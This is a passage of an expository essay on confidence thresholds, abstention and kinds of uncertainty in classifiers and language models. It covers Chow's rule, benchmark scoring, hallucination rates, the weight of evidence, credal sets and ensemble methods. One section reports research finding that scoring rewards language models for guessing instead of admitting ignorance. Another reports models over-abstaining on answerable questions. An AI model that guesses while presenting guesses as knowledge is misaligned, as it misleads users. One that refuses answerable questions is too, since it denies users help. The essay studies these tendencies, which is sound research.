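- One wants to know whether it is safe to fly a week after an operation. That customer should talk to a doctor.
- One asks whether it will rain on a wedding day eleven months from now. Nobody can do much better than the climate records, so the couple will have to accept the risk or hire a tent.

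With a threshold of 0.9, all five get "I don't know". Better calibration would not help, because the 0.6 is already correct. The main objection to the threshold rule is that it gives the same output in situations that call for different actions.

The reason for the uncertainty can also affect whether the assistant should answer at all. Suppose its chance of being right is 0.8 for both the museum and the wedding. Asking "England or Massachusetts?" takes a few seconds and resolves the ambiguity, so the penalty for abstaining in this way might be 0.02, which puts the threshold at 0.98. The couple have to decide about the tent now, and declining to answer gives them no help. If the penalty for that is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. The assistant should therefore ask about the museum and answer about the wedding, but a rule with one threshold would treat both questions the same way.

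The system that Abdaljalil and colleagues built for checking scientific claims measures support and contradiction separately, but it can give nearly the same confidence score to a claim with no relevant evidence and a claim with strong conflicting evidence. A language model first breaks each claim into conditions. A second model then finds the sentence in the evidence that most strongly supports each condition and the one that most strongly contradicts it. For a claim with one condition, the confidence score is the gap between the two strengths. If no sentence bears on the claim, both strengths are near 0, and so is the gap. If one study strongly supports the claim and another strongly contradicts it, both strengths might be 0.9, which makes the gap 0.

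The system labels the claim without evidence "not enough information". It labels the claim with conflicting studies "refuted", because its rules give contradicting evidence priority over supporting evidence. Both scores fall below the threshold, so the system abstains on both claims. A scientist would look for more studies on the first claim and compare the existing studies on the second.

Some abstentions have nothing to do with low confidence. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, lists three grounds for declining to answer: the question, the model's knowledge and human values. A question may be ambiguous or ask for something nobody could know. A model might also be certain how to make a poison and still have good reason not to explain it. The survey proposes scoring the three grounds separately and combining the scores into one number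 for how far to abstain. Users who saw only that number could not tell which grounds had led the model to abstain.

### Letting the cost depend on the reason

The natural reply is that Chow's rule was only ever the simplest case. It compares two actions, but the same method works for any number of actions and reasons:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(reason | input) × cost of the action given that reason

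The system then takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose the assistant has decided not to answer yet, and the question is either ambiguous or about an obscure fact. Asking the customer what they meant costs 0.05 if the question was ambiguous and 0.30 if it was clear. Searching costs 0.10 if the question was clear and 0.50 if it was ambiguous, since the assistant may look up the wrong thing. If q is the probability that the question was ambiguous, then

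cost of asking = 0.30 − 0.25q
cost of searching = 0.10 + 0.40q

The two are equal when q is about 0.31, so the assistant should ask if q is higher and search if it is lower.

This answers the objection in theory, since probabilities can represent reasons as well as answers. But the assistant has to estimate q, which the confidence score doesn't provide. A score of 0.6 is compatible with any q from 0 to 1. The system needs a separate way to detect each reason, and the people who run it have to decide how bad each action would be for each reason.

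Engineers have built some of these detectors. A program can find unfamiliar cases by estimating how common similar inputs were in the training data and applying a second threshold to that estimate. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that does not make predictions for patients younger than those in its training data. A program can decide when to consult a person by estimating whether the person is more likely to be right than the program is. This requires a record of that person's answers to similar cases and a value assigned to their time. The person may also have information that the program lacks, such as the result of a new test.

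Language models can state in words why they are abstaining. Wen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of wording: saying the model can't help, rejecting the question, giving several views without choosing one, answering cautiously with a disclaimer, and admitting a lack of knowledge. The wording is useful only if the model has identified the right reason. Wen and colleagues note that whether a question has an answer is hard to express as confidence.

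A list of reasons, like a list of breeds, can be incomplete. A designer can add "some other reason" and send those cases to a person, but the program still has to detect them. How well the reply works therefore depends on how reliably a system can detect each kind of ignorance.

### Why language models guess

A language model can answer "I don't know" without any special mechanism, and one that never states a falsehood is easy to build. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Real models often guess instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

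Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way researchers mark tests. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In Chow's terms, abstaining then carries the same penalty as a mistake, so c is 1 and the threshold is 0. A model that names a random date for each of 1,000 strangers' birthdays would score about three points on average, while one that always answers "I don't know" would score none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth could give partial credit, but its marking guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than an answer rated as fair despite containing falsehoods. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

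Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence target t in its instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 a mistake loses 9 points, and with t = 0.5 it loses 1. This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. If the instructions leave the target out, a cautious model and a bold one may each be best for different users, and the test can't rank them fairly. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the marking of the popular benchmarks themselves, because a few specialist tests would not outweigh the reward for guessing on all the others.

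The calculation is correct, and developers plausibly respond to it. But Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with theory and a survey of benchmarks, and did not retrain a model under the new marking to see whether it guessed less. Their scheme also has only one kind of abstention, which they acknowledge, calling right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy" that leaves out hedging and asking questions.

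### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, made the same complaint about marking when it launched a test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which models answer factual questions on subjects including law, health, business and software from memory, without search tools. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as 0. This scoring corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5.

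The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, had 50%. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra had 55% and 59% at the same setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

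The table converts the rates into shares of all the questions, because a rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. Some entries are approximate because they come from combining the published figures. The last column shows the score if a mistake lost 9 points instead of 1, as it would with a confidence target of 0.9.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if a mistake loses 9 points |
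|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | −29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the test, even though it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on more than half of the questions it didn't get right. There were relatively few such questions, so only 12% of its responses were wrong. If a mistake is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, the order changes completely, with Gemini 4 Argon the best of the four and both Claude models worse than a program that always abstains. This comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models, since they might have abstained more if they had been told about the larger penalty.

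Artificial Analysis describes the hallucination rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know the answer. But the formula counts every wrong answer, including answers that were likely to be right. Suppose a model had a 0.6 chance of being right on every question. It would maximise its expected net score by answering all of them, with an expected score of 20 and a rate of 100%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a score of 0. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the test, at 8%. A low rate is therefore a good sign only in a model that also gets many questions right, as the two Gemini models do.

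The term "hallucination rate" can also refer to different measurements. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and later the same day as 2%. The 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience evidently measures something else.

Leading models have improved on this test. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The four in the table give several times as many right answers as wrong ones, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. But the range from 4% to 59% shows that leading developers have made very different choices about guessing. The way popular benchmarks are scored can't fully explain this difference, since the same benchmarks are available to all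 of them.

Models can also abstain too much. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, reports that GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 about 49% each. It calls this over-abstaining and suggests that models should at least tell users where to find reliable information. The percentages alone don't show that the models were too cautious, because they may not have known the answers. The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B is clearer. Both identified the subject of the question correctly 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions and Gemma to 59%. Most of that difference came from Llama abstaining more often, which did not reduce its share of right answers relative to Gemma's.

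Developers can train a model to abstain more, but the results are mixed. Wen and colleagues describe several studies in which adding "I don't know" examples to the training data improved abstention, and two in which models also began to decline questions they should have answered. Findings also conflict on whether the training carries over to new subjects. The two teams that found excessive refusals reduced them by training the models on pairs of responses to prefer an answer when they could give a correct one and "I don't know" otherwise.

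## Too little evidence behind the number

Two equal confidence scores can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and a threshold rule treats them alike. Suppose the owners of the dog website check three photographs that the classifier labelled "Laekenois" and find all three labels right. They also check 1,000 labelled "Labrador" and find 800 right. A cautious estimate, worked out below, puts the classifier's accuracy at 0.8 for both labels, so a threshold of 0.75 accepts both. But the plausible range for that accuracy is about 0.47 to 0.99 for "Laekenois", compared with 0.78 to 0.82 for "Labrador".

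The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) under the name "weight of arguments", which many writers now call the weight of evidence. It is the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but Keynes held that it always adds weight. He also thought that people can compare the weights of two arguments only in certain cases.

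### A new coin and a tested coin

Statisticians often use a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), to describe beliefs about a coin's chance of heads. The numbers a and b work like counts of heads and tails, and the probability of heads on the next toss is a / (a + b). After h more heads and t more tails, the distribution becomes Beta(a + h, b + t).

For a new coin of unknown make, a common starting point is Beta(1, 1), which treats every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If somebody then tosses it 998 times and gets 499 heads, the distribution becomes Beta(500, 500). The probability of heads is 0.5 before and after all that work. Three heads in a row would affect the two states of belief very differently:

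new coin: (1 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.8

tested coin: (500 + 3) / (1,000 + 3) ≈ 0.501

The 0.8 for the Laekenois comes from the same sum, with right labels in place of heads.

The philosopher Karl Popper called this the paradox of ideal evidence. If evidence is relevant only when it changes a probability, the 998 tosses were irrelevant to the next one, yet someone who saw them plainly learned something about the coin.

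Weight can increase while the distribution gets wider, so narrowness is not a reliable measure of weight. Suppose the new coin lands heads three times and then tails. The fourth toss adds evidence, but it lowers the probability of heads from 0.80 to 0.67 and raises the standard deviation of the distribution from 0.163 to 0.178.

### Average entropy and disagreement

A neural network does not come with a beta distribution, so engineers look for a substitute. One common method is to train an ensemble, which is a set of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. If the data settle the answer, the members should agree. Gal's thesis helped to popularise a formula that separates their disagreement from the doubt they share:

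H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

H is entropy, the measure of spread used earlier for groups of answers. M is the number of members, pₘ is the prediction of member m, and p̄ is the average prediction. D is the remainder, which is 0 when all members make the same prediction. Researchers usually read the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and D as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two ensembles are choosing between "malamute" and "husky", and both give malamute an average probability of 0.5. Every member of the first assigns it 0.5, while half the members of the second assign it 0 and the other half assign it 1. A confidence score computed from the average is the same for both ensembles, but the formula completely separates them. The formula also applies to the coins, with each possible chance of heads treated as a member of the ensemble.

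| Where the 0.5 comes from | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member says 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half say 0, half say 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| New coin | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Tested coin | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

If every model in the ensemble outputs 0.5, the photograph is probably a poor one, and the user should take another. If the models' outputs conflict, more training pictures should help.

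The row for the new coin shows a weakness in this reading. Nobody knows anything about the coin, yet the formula classes most of the uncertainty as aleatoric. If the coin turns out to have heads on both sides, no uncertainty will remain after enough tosses. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* makes the general point that average entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain after more data, and that the estimate can be very inaccurate.

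Disagreement among an ensemble's members also has an upper limit. In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) show that disagreement among M equally weighted members can add at most log M to their average entropy. Five members that are each certain of a different breed produce a disagreement of 1.61 (log 5), and no photograph, however strange, can produce more. They write that an ensemble measures disagreement among "existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones".

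### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as rational degrees of belief, can accept everything said about the coins without giving up probability. The single number 0.5 leaves out the weight of evidence, but the distribution over hypotheses contains it. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500) both have an average of 0.5, but the first is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the second is concentrated near 0.5.

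*It's all in your head* (2026) defends the view that one kind of probability describes all uncertainty, whether it comes from ignorance or from chance. It relies on a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose someone thinks the order of heads and tails makes no difference to how probable a series is, however long the series. De Finetti proved that this person must assign the same probabilities as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and has a probability distribution over that chance. Ignorance about the coin therefore affects the probabilities of whole series. For example, the probability of three heads in a row is 0.25 for the new coin and 0.125 for the tested one.

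The difference doesn't matter for a single bet if the bettor cares only about the average return. A ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads is worth 50p with either coin. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also accept that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent who has to decide now.

The amount of evidence behind a confidence score matters a great deal to someone who could wait and learn more. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* uses this idea to replace the usual split between the two kinds of uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as the expected loss from the action that currently looks best, then examines how much new data would reduce that loss. If the task is to call the next toss correctly, the expected loss is the chance of a wrong call.

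| Chance of a wrong call | New coin | Tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After one trial toss | 0.333 | 0.4995 |
| After unlimited trial tosses | 0.25 | 0.487 |

You learn much more from one trial toss of the new coin than from one of the tested coin, which adds almost nothing to what you know. Similarly, website owners who can pay for a hundred more expert checks should use them on the Laekenois.

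The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule can reflect this. If an abstention sends the photograph to an expert, whose label then improves the classifier, the penalty should be lower for a Laekenois than for a Labrador, so the threshold for the Laekenois should be higher.

The amount of evidence also matters when many answers depend on the same estimate. The owners should expect about 200 errors in the next 1,000 photographs with each label. The number will probably be between 170 and 230 for the Labradors, but it could easily be 10 or 500 for the Laekenois. This difference matters to anyone who has to guard against a very high total.

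### Knight's uncertainty and Ellsberg's choices

All of this assumes that people can put a distribution on what they do not know. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that often they cannot. He used "risk" for cases with measurable probabilities and "uncertainty" for those without. A champagne maker who knows what share of bottles burst each year can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone launching a new kind of product has no such record. A Bayesian could still write down a distribution for the product's sales, but in Knight's view it would not measure anything.

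*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) gives Knight's term as one of several names for doubt about whether an analysis has the right variables, categories and type of model. It treats this doubt as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One source of the doubt is possibilities that nobody has listed.

Daniel Ellsberg, another economist, gave the idea a sharper form in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone offers a person two choices, each with a prize of £100:

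- win if the ball is red, or win if it is black
- win if the ball is red or yellow, or win if it is black or yellow

Many people choose red over black in one case and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" in the other. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. The first choice requires thinking red more probable than black, while the second requires thinking black more probable than red, since both options include yellow.

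People who choose this way are avoiding bets with unknown odds. Red has a chance of exactly 1/3 and "black or yellow" exactly 2/3, while black could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Anyone who judges each bet by its worst case will make these choices.

Ellsberg's choices show that people do not behave as Bayesians, but not that they are right to do so. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a fair coin can remove the unknown odds. Someone who bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails has a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn, which is the same chance as for red. A bet on a colour of one's own choice is therefore never worse than a bet on red. This weakens the case for avoiding unknown odds, but only for someone who can choose the colour.

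### Credal sets

A credal set represents beliefs with many probability distributions. For Ellsberg's urn, it would contain every distribution that gives red 1/3 and divides the other 2/3 between black and yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists uses of such models in statistics, psychology, behavioural economics and other fields.

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that machine learning needs credal sets or something similar. In their opening example, the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a pack of cards is 1/52 if the pack is complete and standard, but an unknown pack may have duplicates, missing cards or jokers. They object that a Bayesian must still assign the possible packs probabilities that sum to one, even with no basis for choosing them.

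The choice of a "neutral" spread depends on how one describes the problem. Treating every chance of heads as equally likely gives a probability of 0.5 that the chance of heads is below one half, but treating every chance of two heads in two tosses as equally likely gives 0.25.

Manchingal and colleagues also say that a Bayesian distribution can look much the same with weak evidence as with none. Beta(1, 1) looks nothing like the Beta(500, 500) of the other coin, but it can describe two people who know very different amounts. One knows nothing about how the coin was made, and the other knows it came from a factory that makes coins with every chance of heads in equal numbers. A credal set separates them by using many distributions for the first person and only one for the second.

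Evidence can also favour a group of answers without favouring any one of them. For example, a pale, wolfish face may show that a dog is a malamute or a husky, but not which. A single distribution has to divide that support between the two breeds, whereas a credal set (a set of distributions) can include every division in which their probabilities add up to 0.9.

A credal set gives a simple measure of weight if the distributions in it are suitably limited. One such set contains every beta distribution in which a and b add up to 2. After n tosses with h heads, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from h / (n + 2) to (h + 2) / (n + 2), an interval of width 2 / (n + 2). It runs from 0 to 1 for the new coin, from 0.6 to 1 after three heads, and from 0.499 to 0.501 after the 998 tosses. A tail after three heads narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 0.83, although it increased the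 standard deviation of the single distribution. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) develops the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure weight by imprecision and uses it to answer Popper. The 998 tosses leave the probability centred on 0.5 but reduce the width of the interval from 1 to 0.002.

Manchingal and colleagues report that, on a standard collection of small pictures, networks built on these ideas recognised unfamiliar images better than Bayesian networks and ensembles did, and combined high accuracy with good calibration. These results are a good reason to use such networks, but they do not show that Bayesians misdescribe ignorance. They concede that a hierarchical Bayesian model, which puts priors over priors, could also represent epistemic uncertainty, and object mainly to the amount of computation it needs. When a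 user needs one probability, their own systems also reduce the credal set to a single number, its centre.

### Objections to credal sets

The intervals for the coin narrowed only because a and b had to add up to 2. Without this cap, the set would include distributions such as Beta(1, 1,000,000), which three heads hardly change. The interval would run from 0 to 1 and no finite number of tosses would narrow it, so complete ignorance, taken literally, prevents learning. The philosopher Lee Elkin, whose dissertation is broadly favourable to sets of probabilities, also found shortcomings in how they handle inductive reasoning. A cap fixes the problem, but somebody has to choose it, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

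Another objection is dilation, in which learning something makes a precise probability vague. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a mystery coin, whose chance of heads, m, could be anything from 0 to 1. The fair coin has a probability of heads of 0.5. An observer then reports only that the two coins matched. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is now

0.5m / [0.5m + 0.5(1 − m)] = m

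which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the observer had reported that the coins differed, the answer would have been 1 − m, which is just as vague. Either report turns 0.5 into an interval from 0 to 1, so the person knows in advance that this will happen.

Dilation can make information seem harmful. A 40p ticket that pays £1 if the fair coin landed heads is a good buy before the report. Someone who judges bets by the worst case would refuse it after either report, and might pay to avoid hearing one. A Bayesian with an average of 0.5 for m would keep the probability of heads at 0.5 and buy the ticket.

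The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the "so-called problem of dilation". One possible defence is that the report does connect the fair coin to something the person knows nothing about, and a vague probability reflects that connection. This makes the wide interval easier to accept, but it does less to justify paying to remain ignorant. That fault comes as much from the worst-case rule as from the set.

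Sets of probabilities are also hard to score. A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting a single probability. An interval from 0 to 1 is never wrong, but it is useless, so any score for sets must trade accuracy against precision. *Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Manchingal, 2025), adds the distance between the prediction and the true answer to a penalty for the size of the credal set. The user has to choose a parameter that sets the balance between the two.

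### Scoring a distribution over probabilities

The Bayesian alternative has a similar difficulty when engineers try to train it directly. Some systems output a second-order distribution, a distribution over possible probabilities, like Beta(1, 1) for the coin. Training them requires a penalty that is lowest when the distribution accurately represents the system's uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) conclude in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that there seems to be no such penalty.

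Suppose a program reports a distribution and receives a penalty that depends on its report and on the next coin toss. The probability of heads is 0.5 under both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(500, 500), so every possible report has the same expected penalty under both beliefs. No penalty of this form can therefore make a program report the two beliefs differently.

Predicting two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the new coin from the tested one, since the probability of two heads is 1/3 for the new coin and almost exactly 1/4 for the tested one. But most training sets give each photograph only one label, so researchers who want to use this remedy need several independent answers for the same case.

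*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) adds that epistemic uncertainty has no "ground truth" because it is not a property of the data. Most methods have settings that directly change how much uncertainty they report, which makes the amount largely arbitrary. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues studied a family of networks trained in this way and found that their uncertainty measures are meaningful only in relative terms. Such a measure might still help decide which of two photographs to send to an expert first.

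### Tan's objection to the word "uncertainty"

Vaughn Tan, who leads public discussions on not-knowing, argues in *Not-knowing discussion #5* (2023) that machine learning has appropriated the word "uncertainty". Knight used it for what nobody can measure, but engineers use it for what their methods can measure. Tan thinks this usage gives false comfort because it implies that they have brought true uncertainty under control.

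Tan's discussion group listed four sources of not knowing in machine learning:

- poor data, such as incomplete or biased collections
- opaque models, whose workings nobody clearly understands
- ambiguity in the data, as with names for colours
- the subjectivity of experience, since people perceive and name things differently

In Tan's view, only poor data and opaque models currently have workable technical remedies, and neither is true uncertainty in Knight's sense. Ambiguity and subjectivity may leave a question without one settled answer, which is a different problem from having too little evidence.

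Tan's complaint about wording is only partly convincing. Statisticians had used "uncertainty" for measurable error long before neural networks, and a word can have two meanings without deceiving anyone. Researchers in the field also discuss the limits of their measures at length. Tan's worry about what happens to the numbers is more convincing. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, officials deciding whether to close borders had to supply probabilities with little to base them on. Tan says that such figures often begin as a way to make an assessment transparent, but later become false knowledge that drives decisions.

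The natural reply is that people have to act on some odds anyway. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, quotes the writer Nate Soares, who holds that every decision involves a bet of sorts. An official who refuses to state a probability still has to close the border or leave it open. Suppose closing it does 1 unit of harm and prevents an outbreak that would do 20. Closing is then better if the probability of an outbreak exceeds 0.05. An official who leaves the border open acts like someone who thinks the probability is lower than that.

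The decision reveals only whether the official acted as if the probability were above or below 0.05, and a whole range of probabilities would have led to the same choice. According to maximality, a rule for credal sets that DiGiovanni defends, a person should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the probability of an outbreak lies between 0.1 and 0.6, closing the border has the higher expected value throughout, so the official doesn't need a more exact figure. If it lies between 0.01 and 0.3, the rule permits either choice, and the official can decide on other grounds, such as moral constraints.

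DiGiovanni also denies that a guess made under pressure must be what the person believes. Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone considers them equal or cannot rank them. Someone who thinks they are exactly equal in value should switch to the improved option, while someone who cannot rank them may reasonably still be unable to, because the improvement is small compared with their doubt. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of any interval are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that an interval is still less arbitrary than a single number.

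Bayesians can answer that others can check even a poor number and combine it with further evidence. That justifies using a rough figure, but not presenting it as a measurement. Tan's objection still applies to a confidence score printed without any indication of how much evidence supports it.

### Whether the two estimates come apart in practice

Engineers' main response to the problem of weight is to report separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. This helps only if the two estimates respond to different things. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that they interact, although by definition they should not, and that one method attributed nearly all the uncertainty to the aleatoric estimate.

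Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger test on ImageNet. For each of the 12 methods that the entropy formula applied to, they ranked the pictures by average entropy and again by disagreement. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that average entropy and disagreement provide mostly the same information.

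Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous pictures are also rarer in ImageNet, so networks train on fewer of them. de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, therefore reject correlation as a test. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this point and estimated the unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45, though they used a different decomposition. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between a method that measures how far a picture lies from the training data and an ordinary classifier's score. Two separate methods may therefore work better than one formula that divides a single total.

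De Jong and colleagues changed one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change only the epistemic estimate. They then shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric estimate. With the entropy formula, the epistemic estimate fell as the data grew and changed only slightly when labels were shuffled, but the aleatoric estimate usually rose with more data when it should have stayed the same. No method passed every test. In an ensemble trained on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved properly but the aleatoric estimate did not. A high epistemic estimate from such an ensemble could therefore be a fair reason to consult an expert, while the aleatoric estimate is a weaker reason to tell a user that only a new photograph will help.

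Bias can also make an ensemble consistently wrong. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, fitted an ensemble to artificial data from a curve that was hard to learn at one end. The data at that end contained almost no noise, so nearly all the uncertainty was epistemic. The networks missed the curve in the same way, so the method counted their errors as noise and gave high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. Ensembles trained on one dataset also show only how the random start affects the result, not how different data would have changed it.

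These results suggest that Tan is too optimistic about remedies for poor data, because the estimate meant to indicate a shortage of data can be low exactly where the model has failed to learn.

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) disputes this definition with an example in which all the training data come from one type of case, A. Cases of a second type, B, all share one label, which is equally likely to be either of two, and the data from type A carry no information about which. The entropy formula, applied exactly, classes all the uncertainty about type B as epistemic. No amount of data from type A reduces that uncertainty, but one example of type B removes it. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on where the new data come from. The dogs in snow are a milder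 case, since a million more summer photographs might reduce the classifier's uncertainty about them less than a few winter ones would.

Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can depend on the training procedure instead of the epistemic uncertainty. In one experiment, disagreement shrank about a thousandfold while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed the same.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) reports that some researchers question whether the distinction means anything, while Sale and colleagues defend it and blame "particular mathematical frameworks" for its apparent failures. The paper's own derivation yields average entropy, disagreement and a third term, the gap between the model and reality. The first two can be calculated from the model's predictions alone, but calculating the gap generally requires knowing the truth, so it can't be measured by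 comparing an ensemble's members.

A language model can be unsure of the next token because it lacks a fact, as after "Vänern is the largest lake in", or because many continuations are natural, as after "Vänern is". To separate the two, *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If a small model was unsure of the next token and a large one was confident, the small model's uncertainty counted as epistemic. Probes trained on the small model's activations predicted where the large model would be confident, with an AUROC above 0.9. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on code.

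They also tried a method that needs no larger model. It inserts one of the small model's candidate answers into the prompt and repeats the question. A model that lacks a fact should tend to adopt the inserted answer, while a model facing several natural continuations should do so less often. The method distinguished the two cases better than chance. Both results suggest that a language model's internal state contains some information about the source of its uncertainty that its token probabilities alone do not show. The labels depended on what the larger model knew, so if neither model knew a fact, the labeling counted the small model's ignorance as aleatoric.

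## Cases that fit none of the available answers

More pictures of dogs can't make any breed the right answer for a picture of a cat. Clustering programs have the same difficulty. For example, if the two groups of coat lengths are centred on 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, a program that has to score a coat length of 20 has no group that fits it.

That is 16 standard deviations above the long-coated average. The long-coated curve has a height of about 10⁻⁵⁶ there, so under the model such a coat essentially never occurs. But the short-coated curve is lower by a factor of about 2 × 10³¹, and with equal group sizes Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the two heights. The model therefore assigns the animal to the long-coated group with a probability of about 1 − 5 × 10⁻³².

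The animal may be a sheep, or someone may have mistyped 2.0 as 20, in which case the probability should have been 0.5. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the measurement came from one of the two groups and works out which is more likely. Probabilities that must sum to 1 over a fixed list can only compare the entries on that list.

Fuzzy c-means, which compares distances to the centres, gives the same measurement a membership of 0.61, and CAKE, which combines stability and fit, gives it a score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.90 would reject both scores. As the coat gets longer, the fuzzy membership falls towards 0.5 because the ratio of the two distances approaches 1. A membership near 0.5 is safer than a probability of 1, but a dog halfway between the groups also gets 0.5.

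### Networks far from their training data

The logistic classifier for coats has the same fault as the mixture model, since its score approaches 1 as the coat gets longer. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, behave the same way. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with 0. The network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.

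Now take an input x and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α. The input crosses some regions and finally enters one that it never leaves. As *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains, there are no data out there to create further boundaries, so the outermost regions extend without limit. In the last region, the raw score for answer k is

fₖ(αx) = αsₖ + aₖ

where sₖ and aₖ are constants. The answer with the largest s pulls ahead of the others by a gap that grows with α, and softmax turns that gap into a probability approaching 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two answers have identical slopes in a region. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the gap by a constant only means that the same confidence appears further out. A threshold doesn't help either, since these are the scores that pass it most easily.

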